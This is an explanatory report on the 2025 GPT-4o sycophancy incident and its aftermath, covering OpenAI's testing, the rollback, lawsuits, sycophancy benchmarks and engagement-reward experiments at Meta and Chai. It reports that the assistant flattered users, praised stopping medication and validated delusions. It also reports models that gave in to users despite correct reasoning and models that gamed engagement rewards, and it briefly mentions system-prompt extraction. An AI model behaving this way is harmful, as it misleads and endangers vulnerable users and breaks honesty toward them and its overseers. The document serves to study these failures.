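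Naveed and Fain found a similar conflict between accuracy and approval in two studies with about 400 people. Participants either discussed policy questions with an assistant or got its feedback on their emails. Participants found an assistant instructed to put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying than the others, so it would probably have lost an A/B test. Yet in a separate test where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, this assistant was right 82 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the same model without special instructions.

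But Naveed and Fain found that two versions of an assistant instructed to be sycophantic got about the same ratings as the ordinary one. If ChatGPT's users had similar tastes, flattery alone may not explain why HH beat a version that was already sycophantic. HH may have won partly because it was better at other things, such as science and coding. An A/B test compares complete models, so a good overall result can hide a change that users would have disliked on its own.

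Users' reactions to praise may also have changed over time. Praise that is pleasant once can seem irritating or suspicious after a week, and a click on a single response cannot capture that. OpenAI acknowledged in its first post that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. On the July podcast, OpenAI described long-term retention, such as whether people come back three months later, as a sign of value. Retention measures satisfaction better than a thumbs-up does, but a brief trial before a release cannot measure it, and people may keep returning to an assistant that is bad for them.

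### The spot check and the decision to launch

In the remaining check, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", experienced staff talk to the model and judge whether it behaves as it should. The Model Behavior team was responsible for this check and for ChatGPT's tone. One member told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had said HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language.

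Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Perhaps the team discussed the problem there without using the word in its formal feedback. If the employees are right, OpenAI had a fairly precise description of the fault before the release.

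OpenAI later described the decision as a choice between good test results and the subjective impressions of some expert testers. It went with the test results and released HH to all users on April 25, which it has since said was the wrong decision. Willison, commenting on OpenAI's account, considered this the biggest mistake of the episode.

Commercial priorities may have influenced the choice. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success by April 2025, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update. Turley's team had figures showing that users came back more often with HH, and the people who objected had no figures to support their concerns.

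Another weakness was that, under the rules, a failed safety evaluation would automatically stop a release but concerns about personality would not. In April, the testers could only try to persuade the people making the decision. OpenAI promised after the incident to change this.

Giving the testers a veto over every update would have caused other problems. Jessica doubts that people's judgments of a model's personality are stable or reveal much about an update's risk. Experts get used to an old version and may dislike any change. OpenAI has not published how often its testers objected to earlier updates that turned out well, so it is hard to know how seriously its managers should have taken their objections to this one.

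Still, the testers' impression deserved more weight in this case because none of the good results contradicted it. The offline and safety evaluations had not specifically tested for sycophancy, and sycophancy could have improved the A/B test results. OpenAI could have postponed the release for a few days to check. Staff could have written a few hundred prompts containing mediocre work or bad plans, then had people who did not know which version was which compare HH's replies with GG's. This would have produced a measure of sycophancy to consider alongside the other results.

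## How the GPT-4o update was detected and withdrawn

Users began complaining about HH, the GPT-4o update, as soon as OpenAI released it to ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. The company withdrew it after about four days. OpenAI first changed the model's instructions overnight and then restored an earlier version, almost certainly GG, the version from late March, which had already drawn complaints about flattery.

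### Six days in April

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished it on Friday. It gave users little warning that the model's personality would change. Its *Model Release Notes* described improvements to memory and to science and math skills, plus "subtle changes" that would make the model more proactive. Altman announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".

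That Friday, another X user wrote that the model had been "feeling very yes-man like lately". Altman agreed and promised to fix it, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025). A day later, The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) quoted him as conceding that GPT-4o "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery. The complaint does not seem to have surprised him, and the word "lately" suggests the user had noticed the problem before Friday.

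Examples spread on X and Reddit over the weekend. Late on Sunday, about 48 hours after announcing the update, Altman posted that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", though he said parts of it were very good. BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o just got an upgrade that everyone immediately hated* (2025) reproduced the post in full.

OpenAI's staff monitored early usage and user feedback over those two days, and by Sunday they had decided the model's behavior was unacceptable. They changed its system prompt that night and began the rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours, partly because they wanted to keep the service stable. Free users had the earlier version back by the morning of Tuesday, April 29, and Altman said paying users would get it later that day.

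HH was therefore fully live for about four days, from Friday to Tuesday. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, counts 3.5 days. A user who was among the first to get HH and the last to lose it could have had it for nearly five. HH ran with the new system prompt for the last day or two.

OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users in its first post about the incident. Some of them would not have opened ChatGPT during those four days, and the company has not published how many people talked to HH. But even if only one in 10,000 weekly users asked about giving up a medication, that would be 50,000 people in a week.

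### What users saw

Much of what people posted was funny. Josh Whiton asked ChatGPT, in deliberately terrible spelling, to estimate his IQ and say how many people he was "gooder than" at thinking. Its reply put his IQ at 130 to 145 and ranked him above at least 98 percent of people. Another user shared a plan to sell "shit on a stick" as a gag gift. In the reply that Willison reproduced, ChatGPT called the plan "absolutely brilliant" and praised the user's "incredible instinct" for balancing absurdity. The user said it also recommended investing $30,000 in the business.

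Other replies endorsed choices that could cause serious harm. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025) reported that when a Reddit user said they were going to stop taking their medication, ChatGPT's answer began "I am so proud of you". Georgetown Law describes a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT said it was proud of them for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". Hearing such signals can be a symptom of psychosis, so a responsible reply would have urged the user to get medical help.

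In both kinds of conversation, the model seems to have made much the same mistake of approving of whatever the user proposed. The gag gift was a joke, but the advice to spend $30,000 on it would have been dangerous for someone who was serious about the idea and had the savings.

Most of this evidence is screenshots that people shared because they were striking. A screenshot can leave out earlier messages, or custom instructions that told ChatGPT to be supportive. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) is rightly cautious, saying only that ChatGPT "appeared to" praise the decision about medication. Some replies may also have come from GG, since users could not easily tell which version of GPT-4o was answering.

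Results also varied. One user who asked ChatGPT whether they were one of the smartest and most impressive people alive got an emphatic yes, but a reporter who asked the same question got a more restrained compliment. The Star suggested that OpenAI might already have changed the model by then. The screenshots match OpenAI's own description of HH, so there is little reason to doubt the general pattern, but they can't be used to determine how common the dangerous replies were.

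### Why users noticed what the trial had missed

The A/B test added up clicks, choices and return visits, so it could produce a result without anyone reading the model's replies. People on X and Reddit were reading the replies and sharing them. Screenshots of the gag-gift reply were evidence against HH, though a thumbs-up on the same reply in the trial would have counted in its favor.

Users in the trial who got oddly gushing replies also had no easy way to find out that others were getting them. After the full release, people could compare replies, and some began testing the model with absurd questions, which few people in the trial would have had reason to do.

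As with Tay, a public release reached many more users than a small trial would have, so it was much more likely to include the few people who would expose the problem.

The people who complained were not a representative sample. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe them as OpenAI's "most vocal users" and contrast them with the trial participants, who had liked HH. Lambert suggests that HH may have been a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. In that case, both groups could have been right about their own experience. But OpenAI could compare the posted replies with its own rule against sycophancy without knowing what most users thought.

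Lambert quotes Jeff Bezos as saying that when data and anecdotes conflict, the anecdotes are usually right, because the data tend to measure the wrong thing. The anecdotes were right about HH, but always trusting them over the data would be risky. People also post angrily about harmless changes, and a company that reversed every unpopular update would still be training its product on user reactions, using complaints in place of clicks.

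It is hard to tell how much OpenAI's own monitoring helped detect the problem. The company mentioned usage, user feedback and "internal signals" but published no figures, and Altman had conceded the problem on Friday, before there was much to monitor. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. OpenAI could therefore have missed the most dangerous replies unless someone posted them.

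OpenAI's monitoring worked better that June. According to its release notes, the company withdrew a new version of another model, o4-mini, after less than a week because automated tools had detected an increase in content flags. Those tools could detect a problem without public complaints. OpenAI has not described having a similar tool for flattery in April.

Asking GPT-4o about its sycophancy did not help detect the problem. When a BGR writer asked whether it was sycophantic, it denied this, then agreed there was a problem after searching the web and finding the complaints. When another user told ChatGPT that it had become too sycophantic, it replied that noticing this showed more self-awareness than most people have.

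Some people suspected that OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose and withdrew the update only because of the backlash. Lambert heard this from a surprising number of well-respected people in AI but disagrees. He blames a mistake in training and evaluation, and says the leading people who train models' behavior at AI companies are not thinking about user retention. The managers who approve releases may have different priorities, though, and OpenAI's managers had seen that users returned more often with HH. There is no good evidence that anyone at OpenAI set out to make the model flattering, but the company might not have withdrawn HH so quickly if users hadn't complained, because its usage figures were good.

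### The new system prompt and the rollback

A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator extracted the system prompts from before and after Sunday night's change, and Willison compared them. The new version told the model to be direct, to engage "warmly yet honestly" and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

Changing the system prompt can alter a model's behavior for all users without new training. Developers can write a new prompt in minutes and reverse it just as easily, which made a prompt change a good emergency measure. OpenAI later called it a temporary workaround.

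However, a new prompt does not change the model's weights, so it makes flattery less likely without removing the trained tendency. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued during the incident that once training has made a model sycophantic, the developer cannot simply switch the tendency off, The Decoder reported.

The same instruction may therefore help least where the tendency to flatter is strongest. Suppose it cuts the odds of a flattering reply by two-thirds. In a conversation where the model would have flattered the user 50 percent of the time, it now does so 25 percent of the time. Where it would have done so 90 percent of the time, the odds fall from 9:1 to 3:1, so it still flatters the user 75 percent of the time.

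OpenAI has not published how much the new prompt helped. In Naveed and Fain's test of a different model, instructions that emphasized accuracy reduced agreement with users but did not come close to eliminating it. Adler thought the underlying problem was in the training. The day before the rollback, he told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had trained and deployed a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones the company wanted.

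Restoring an earlier checkpoint replaces the weights, which removes whatever the latest training added, including faults nobody has found yet. It also brings back a model whose behavior the developer already knows from public use. But it is slower, and it also removes improvements. OpenAI had to give up HH's gains in science and math to get rid of its flattery.

A rollback also cannot undo what the withdrawn model left behind. HH had adjusted when ChatGPT saved memories about its users, and neither of OpenAI's posts mentions what happened to the memories saved under HH. If ChatGPT had stored a note that someone was proud of having given up their medication, the restored model might have read that note in a later conversation. People may also have acted on HH's advice, and Georgetown Law asks how OpenAI told them that the advice came from a faulty model.

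### Which version came back

Published accounts disagree about which version OpenAI restored. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that it was GG, but *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, names gpt-4o-2024-11-20.

OpenAI almost certainly returned to GG. In its April 29 release notes, OpenAI said it had reverted "the most recent update", and the GPT-4o update before that one is dated March 27. In its second post, OpenAI also said it had returned to the "previous" version. Going back to November would have undone the January and March updates as well. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that OpenAI chose GG because it did not want to lose the March update's gains in math, science and coding.

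The Batch's claim may come from confusion over version names. OpenAI gave developers the March version under the general name chatgpt-4o-latest and promised a dated version "in the coming weeks". Someone looking for HH's predecessor among the dated versions could easily have picked the November one.

The difference matters because GG was already too flattering. On April 22, three days before HH's full release, *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* (Crouse, 2025) reported that users thought the March 27 update had gone too far. In Reddit threads with thousands of upvotes, users described a relentlessly cheerful model that did not push back on even their worst ideas. Altman's remark about "the last couple" of updates also covered GG. The rollback could remove only what HH had added, and some users later came to serious harm during long conversations with versions released before and after HH.

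### Earlier warnings

OpenAI had known for months that its models could be too friendly. Joanne Jang, its head of model behavior, told the Financial Times in October 2024 that after OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's preachy manner with a more cheerful one, the model became "maybe overly friendly". According to Crouse, members of the model behavior team told The Verge in February 2025 that they wanted to get rid of "empty praise".

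In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT. They wrote that it understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the emails to a few colleagues and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this put the new behavior "on our radar".

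The problem described in those emails may predate GG, which came out on March 27. Unless most of them arrived in the last five days of the month, they were about an earlier version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention a series of updates that year that made ChatGPT behave more like a friend and confidant, so the change may have built up over several releases and become obvious with HH.

The emails also show a weakness in relying on complaints. The people who objected in April found the flattery annoying or ridiculous, but those who wrote in March were delighted and would probably have clicked thumbs-up in a rating system. An assistant that flattered more skillfully could affect many users like them while provoking fewer complaints. Georgetown Law notes that experts have warned about this subtler flattery, since the April update was unusually obvious.

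### Measurements from outside OpenAI

The main accounts of the incident do not include a figure for how much more sycophantic HH was than GG, so the best evidence of an increase is the sudden wave of complaints and OpenAI's statement that the update made the model "noticeably more sycophantic".

Outsiders had only a few days to compare the updated GPT-4o with the version it replaced. Developers could probably reach the update through the model name chatgpt-4o-latest, which always pointed to the newest ChatGPT model. The same name had pointed to the earlier version before the update and would do so again after the rollback, so researchers had to run the same prompts on both versions and record the dates. Anyone who started after the rollback could no longer test the update.

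Adler, who had previously led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, published tests on May 8, nine days after the rollback, of whether OpenAI had fixed ChatGPT's sycophancy. But tests run after the rollback can measure only the sycophancy that remained. Showing how much the HH update had added would also require results from the same tests in April.

Even with access to both versions, a tester could not have relied on a single sycophancy score. The four tests in *Syco-bench*, an independent benchmark, measure whether a model sides with the user in a dispute with a friend, whether its opinions follow the user's, whether it favors ideas presented as the user's own, and whether it goes along with delusions. Scores on the four tests were only weakly correlated across the models tested, so a model could do well on the first three and still encourage a user who hears radio signals in the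 walls. *Syco-bench* acknowledges that the weak correlations might also mean that some of the tests do not measure sycophancy very well.

*Syco-bench* also runs each model with and without the system prompt from its public website, a method that would be useful for studying the April incident. If OpenAI still has both the HH and GG checkpoints, it could test each with the old and new prompts and publish the results. Comparing the four combinations would show how much of the flattery came from the April training, and how much Sunday night's new prompt had removed before the rollback began.

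## What OpenAI changed afterward and what later measurements show

After withdrawing HH, OpenAI promised to test models for sycophancy before release and to treat concerns about a model's behavior as grounds for blocking its release. Its next main model, GPT-5, was much less sycophantic by the company's own measurements. But OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, and in the months before that, some people had mental health crises during long conversations with ChatGPT.

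### Which promises OpenAI kept

OpenAI made its promises in its second post about the incident, on May 2, 2025. Outsiders can check whether it kept them mainly by reading its release notes and its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models.

| Promise | Public evidence since then |
|---|---|
| Let behavior problems block a release, even if A/B tests look good | No known case of a blocked release |
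| Test for sycophancy before release | Scores for GPT-5, but no sycophancy section in two later system cards |
| Add an opt-in "alpha" trial in some cases | Early access for selected partners, but no known opt-in trial of ChatGPT's default model |
| Give spot checks more weight | None that outsiders can verify |
| Announce small updates and explain their known limitations | Many announcements, few limitations |

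The promise about blocking releases is the hardest to check, because the public usually doesn't learn about models that OpenAI decides not to release. In August 2026, OpenAI made a decision that resembled the one in April 2025, when it replaced ChatGPT's everyday model, GPT-5.5 Instant, with two versions of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for that release, reports that the larger version did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm. In those conversations, 9.9 percent of its messages broke OpenAI's safety policy, up from 3.3 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI released it anyway, noting that a trial with real users had shown no increase in bad responses.

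The new model still did better on this test than the May 2026 version, and the trial had at least tested for harmful responses, whereas the HH trial had measured what users liked. But harmful responses are rare in ordinary use, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) had warned that small trials measure them imprecisely. Suppose an old model gives one harmful response in every 100,000, and a trial covers 200,000 responses from its replacement. The trial should find about two if the new model gives them at the same rate, but it has a 24 percent chance of finding two or fewer even if the new model gives them twice as often.

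In October 2025, OpenAI added tests related to sycophancy to its standard safety testing, covering emotional reliance on ChatGPT and mental health emergencies. When it released GPT-5.1 a month later, it disclosed that the model did slightly worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance. These tests cover some of the worst possible effects of flattery, but a model could pass them and still praise every user's business plan. Neither the GPT-5.1 card nor the August 2026 card has a section on sycophancy itself, though OpenAI may still test for it privately.

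There is little evidence of an alpha phase. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, but OpenAI had promised to hear from users who volunteered.

OpenAI has done better at announcing small changes. In March 2026, it announced an update to reduce teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe", which can keep people chatting. But its release notes mostly describe improvements, and some entries came late. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI cut the time that GPT-5.2 spent thinking because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It also lowered the "Extended" thinking setting by accident. The release notes covered both changes in an entry dated February 4, when OpenAI fixed the mistake.

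### Why the rollback did not end the problem

The rollback restored GG, which Altman had also described as too sycophantic. GPT-4o then remained the default for another 100 days, until GPT-5 came out on August 7, and OpenAI announced no further retraining of GPT-4o during that time. Even if HH was much more sycophantic than GG, it was live for only a few days, so GG had far longer to affect people.

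Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital and three died. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation. It told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies. Some people used ChatGPT for many hours every day.

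The investigation shows that these crises happened and that ChatGPT sometimes encouraged the beliefs involved. It does not show how many of these people would have become ill anyway, and because it is a collection of cases, it cannot show how common such crises were. It also does not measure the effect of the April update, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a problem that lasted through the spring and summer.

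OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 percent of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These figures are also hard to interpret, because they come from conversations after GPT-5's release and because some people with psychosis will use any product this popular. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, researchers would need to know how the same or similar people fared without it.

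An earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had a similar limitation. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more.

### The lawsuits

The best-known lawsuit concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024. He started talking to it about suicide in March 2025 and took his own life in April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis hotline but also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him instructions related to the method.

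His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. Their *Complaint* (2025) includes claims of defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. They allege that ChatGPT "pulled Adam deeper into a dark and hopeless place" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). In a November court filing, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had risk factors before he began using ChatGPT, and that he had misused the product, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case*. It also claimed protection under Section 230, a US law that shields online services from liability for content that others provide.

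Adam was discussing suicide with ChatGPT weeks before OpenAI released HH, so HH cannot explain how these conversations began. The case is about the design of GPT-4o more generally and how its safeguards worked over a long series of conversations. After the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that those safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, which supports part of the parents' account but does not establish what caused Adam's death.

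In February 2026, California's courts combined the Raine case and similar suits into one proceeding in San Francisco. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, lists it as number 5431. The Raine case appears to have had no verdict or settlement by early December.

In a separate federal suit, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI tried and failed to stop the suit, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. This lets the case continue but does not establish that the allegations are true.

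*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts eight new suits against the company by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one week of October 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three suits that week, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. The states' suits cover more than the April 2025 incident, and many of their claims resemble ones that states had recently settled with Meta.

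### How much less sycophantic was GPT-5?

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic by scoring its responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal in reinforcement learning. This addressed the suspected cause of the April drift more directly than a new system prompt could. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes two ways OpenAI then measured the result.

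The first was an offline evaluation using messages that resembled real ones and could draw out a sycophantic reply. GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast everyday model 0.052, and its slower reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. OpenAI describes the underlying measure as a score for the level of sycophancy, so these numbers are not necessarily the share of replies that were sycophantic. A few extremely flattering replies might produce the same score as many slightly flattering ones.

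The second measurement used a random sample of replies to real users in early A/B tests. Sycophancy was less common with the everyday GPT-5 model than with GPT-4o, by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying users.

The offline test gives both models the same difficult messages, so differences between users cannot affect the comparison, but it does not show how often sycophancy occurs in everyday use. The live measurement reflects everyday use, including any change in how people talk to the new model. However, OpenAI published only the relative fall, so the remaining rate is unknown. A 69 percent fall would leave about 1.2 percent of replies to free users sycophantic if GPT-4o's rate had been 4 percent, but only about 0.12 percent if it had been 0.4 percent.

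The everyday model's offline score fell by 64 percent, close to the live results. This is reassuring because a model that had only learned to handle the test messages would probably have improved less with real users. But OpenAI does not say whether the same kind of grader produced both the training reward and the test results. If so, and the grader missed subtle flattery, GPT-5 could have learned subtler flattery without either measurement showing it. The thumbs-up ratings in the HH trial had a similar weakness.

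Outside researchers also found GPT-5 safer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at recognizing mental health problems and more specific in its advice. An MIT lab found it much better in simulated crises. It still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots, and the Stanford team's leader said it could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation.

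OpenAI updated the model again that October with help from more than 170 mental health experts, and reported that the update reduced responses falling short of its standards by 65 to 80 percent. These results make it likely that GPT-5 was an improvement, though none of them compares it with HH. OpenAI measured sycophancy against the most recent GPT-4o.

### Newer tests of current assistants

Other companies' models are also sycophantic in some conversations. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, which Willison quoted in May 2026, Anthropic used an automatic classifier to judge whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, and gave praise in proportion to merit. The classifier found sycophancy in 9 percent of guidance conversations, but in 38 percent of those about spirituality and 25 percent of those about relationships.

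These figures don't show whether Claude was more or less sycophantic than GPT-5, because Anthropic counted whole conversations in which people sought guidance, whereas OpenAI scored individual responses to a different set of messages. The differences between topics are more informative. A developer that tested only an average conversation could miss a serious problem with relationship advice, where the assistant usually gets one side of the story and cannot check it.

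Conversation length also matters. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who was confidently wrong and never changed their mind. In one set of 100 conversations, the user's opening question assumed something false, and in another it relied on a stereotype. The simulated user read each reply and chose a new way to argue, for up to 25 turns. Tang and colleagues counted a model as giving in only when it stated the false claim or stereotype as a general truth.

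| Model | False claim, within 5 turns | False claim, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

In 2 to 8 percent of the false-claim cases, the model never gave the correct answer, so not all of the failures were sycophancy. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged every conversation, including its own, although a human annotator agreed with 88 percent of a sample of its verdicts. Few real users would argue about one fact for 25 turns, but a five-turn test would have missed most of GPT-5.6 Terra's failures, and the people in the Times investigation often talked to ChatGPT for hours.

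The models often gave in to users even when their written reasoning contained the correct answer. In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that stoplights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek correctly explained that they detect metal, but gave in on the twelfth turn. Its written reasoning had described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply contained none. Among models whose reasoning Tang and colleagues could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 percent of the analyzed replies in which the model gave in, so better factual knowledge would not have prevented those failures.

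Developers could probably reduce sycophancy by changing how they train models, since it comes mostly from the later stages of training. Yao and colleagues found that when the user proposed a specific alternative, most fine-tuned models gave up high-confidence answers as often as uncertain ones. Yang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning generally added the most social sycophancy, such as excessive validation. A developer that corrected only its reward signals could therefore leave an important source of sycophancy in place.

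### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

Many users disliked it when OpenAI made ChatGPT less flattering. Some found GPT-5 cold and felt that they had lost a friend. LatestLY's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5 Update With New Modes* (2025) reported that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for all paying users within a week of GPT-5's launch. OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer while trying not to make it sycophantic, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5 To Make It Warmer And Friendlier*.

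Users who were attached to GPT-4o may have liked its humor or style, or been used to it, so their attachment does not show that they wanted flattery. An assistant can be warm without agreeing with the user. But if users reward both warmth and agreement, a company that uses their reactions to train for warmth may get more agreement as well.

In October 2025, Turley told OpenAI's staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer model was not connecting with users. He called the situation a "Code Orange". According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, his message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Also in October, Altman said OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems, and the company began to offer more choice over ChatGPT's personality.

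The memo does not prove that OpenAI made its models more sycophantic to reach the target. More people might return to an assistant because it is faster or more accurate. Still, daily use was one of the measures that had favored HH.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, two weeks after announcing the date, but left it available to outside developers at the time. It continued to adjust its newer models, making GPT-5.2 more conversational in January and more "measured and grounded" in February. In May it made the default model more personal, and Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) noted that this could increase people's reliance on it. More personalization also makes testing models with users' stored information more important.

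User reactions also influenced GPT-5 through its router, a component of the launch version that chose which model would answer each message. OpenAI continuously trained the router on signals that included users' preferences, their decisions to switch models, and measured correctness. If people preferred the answers of a more agreeable model, the router could learn to choose it more often, even if the models themselves didn't change. There is no public evidence that this happened, but sycophancy scores from testing each model separately would not detect it.

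### What OpenAI publishes and what Georgetown proposed

Much of the evidence about OpenAI's progress comes from OpenAI. In November 2025, Georgetown Law (2025) criticized the company for publishing occasional snapshots based on measures it chose itself. It also listed 17 ways AI companies could reduce the risks of sycophancy, several of which would give outsiders more to check.

| Georgetown's proposal | What OpenAI has made public |
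|---|---|
| Publish safety tests, including sycophancy results, before a release | Sycophancy scores for GPT-5, and other safety results with later models |
| Allow independent audits that government agencies can at least review | No known audit of sycophancy |
| Log incidents and the specific fixes | Detailed posts about some incidents and brief release notes about others |
| Notify users who received harmful sycophantic replies | No known notices to HH's users |
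| Test the effects of memory and long conversations | Simulated long conversations about mental health, but no known comparison of sycophancy with and without memory |
| Check training data for rewards for agreement | A general account of the April rewards, without the data |

An audit of the training data would do the most to explain the April incident, and it would not require OpenAI to publish private conversations. Notifying users would be harder because the company would need to search old conversations for harmful advice, but it could have started with those in which people mentioned stopping medication.

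Publishing test results before each release would help only if the tests stayed comparable. In its August 2026 card, OpenAI warns readers not to compare the scores with those in earlier cards, because the tests, policies and graders change. OpenAI has good reason to replace a test that every model passes, and in the card it partly makes up for the lost comparisons by running several recent models on the same tests. It could do that for sycophancy too, always including GPT-4o as a reference point.

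If a score were required, a company could also train its models to avoid obvious praise on a known test while they still approved of users' bad decisions in subtler ways. Independent auditors would need private test conversations that they changed regularly, including long ones and ones with stored memories. Georgetown's list includes a call for audits but does not specify such a test.

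## Meta's live test of training on heart reactions

Meta has published measurements of how its assistant's behavior changed as training gave more weight to user reactions, but OpenAI has not done the same for the weight it gave users' clicks in training ChatGPT. In May 2025, a few weeks after OpenAI withdrew HH, Han and colleagues compared three versions of a model that differed only in how strongly their training rewarded predicted heart reactions. In a live test, the version with the strongest reward got 28 percent more hearts than the version with none. It also scored lower for helpfulness, and its responses included "bye" about four times as often, sometimes in every message of a conversation.

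### Chai's earlier experiments on engagement

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of whether data on past users' behavior could make these bots more engaging. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message, and a small reward model chose the one that the user saw. This method did not change the chatbot's weights.

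The reward model needed no paid ratings. One version predicted whether the user would keep talking, another whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a new one, and a third whether both would happen. Chai gave each version to a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared these groups with one whose chatbot had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
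|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Chai reported increases in conversation length of up to 70 percent across its experiments. The paper's summary attributes the 30 percent gain in retention to these longer conversations, but this does not fit the table well, because the version that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on retention. A developer who trains on one reaction therefore cannot assume that the others will improve too. Chai measured only engagement, so its results do not show whether the replies became more useful, more flattering or both.

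### How Meta learned to predict hearts

To choose which reaction to train on, Meta's researchers compared new users' reactions on their first day with Meta AI to whether those users were still active one to two weeks later. After controlling for how much people used the assistant that first day, they found that a ten-point increase in the percentage of hearts was associated with 8 percent higher odds of staying, compared with 5 percent higher odds for thumbs-up and 7 percent lower odds for thumbs-down. Hearts were the best predictor of the three, but this does not show that responses that earn hearts cause users to stay. People who already like the assistant may be more likely both to give hearts and to return.

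Users put a heart on only about one message in a thousand, so a random sample would have contained very few. Han and colleagues instead built a set of a million replies, 100,000 of which had received a heart, about 100 times the natural rate. Each example included up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. They used this set to train a reward model, based on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, to estimate the chance that a reply would get a heart. When given a reply with a heart and one without, the model scored the reply with the heart higher about 85 percent of the time.

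The two replies usually came from different conversations, so the reward model might learn which conversations attract hearts and be useless for choosing between two replies to the same message. Han and colleagues checked this with a public dataset in which people had picked the better of two responses. They discarded one response from each pair and trained a model on the rest. It was only about 3 percent less accurate at picking the better response than a model trained on full pairs.

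That is reassuring about the method, but the dataset was much cleaner than Meta's. Someone had judged every response in it, whereas most replies in a chat app get no reaction, and a missing heart may only mean that the user didn't bother to react.

### Three versions of one model

The researchers then trained three versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. The helpfulness and safety weights were fixed and added up to 1. The weight on predicted hearts was 0 ("baseline"), 0.1 ("moderate") or 0.3 ("aggressive"), so hearts made up about 9 percent of the total weight in the moderate version and 23 percent in the aggressive one.

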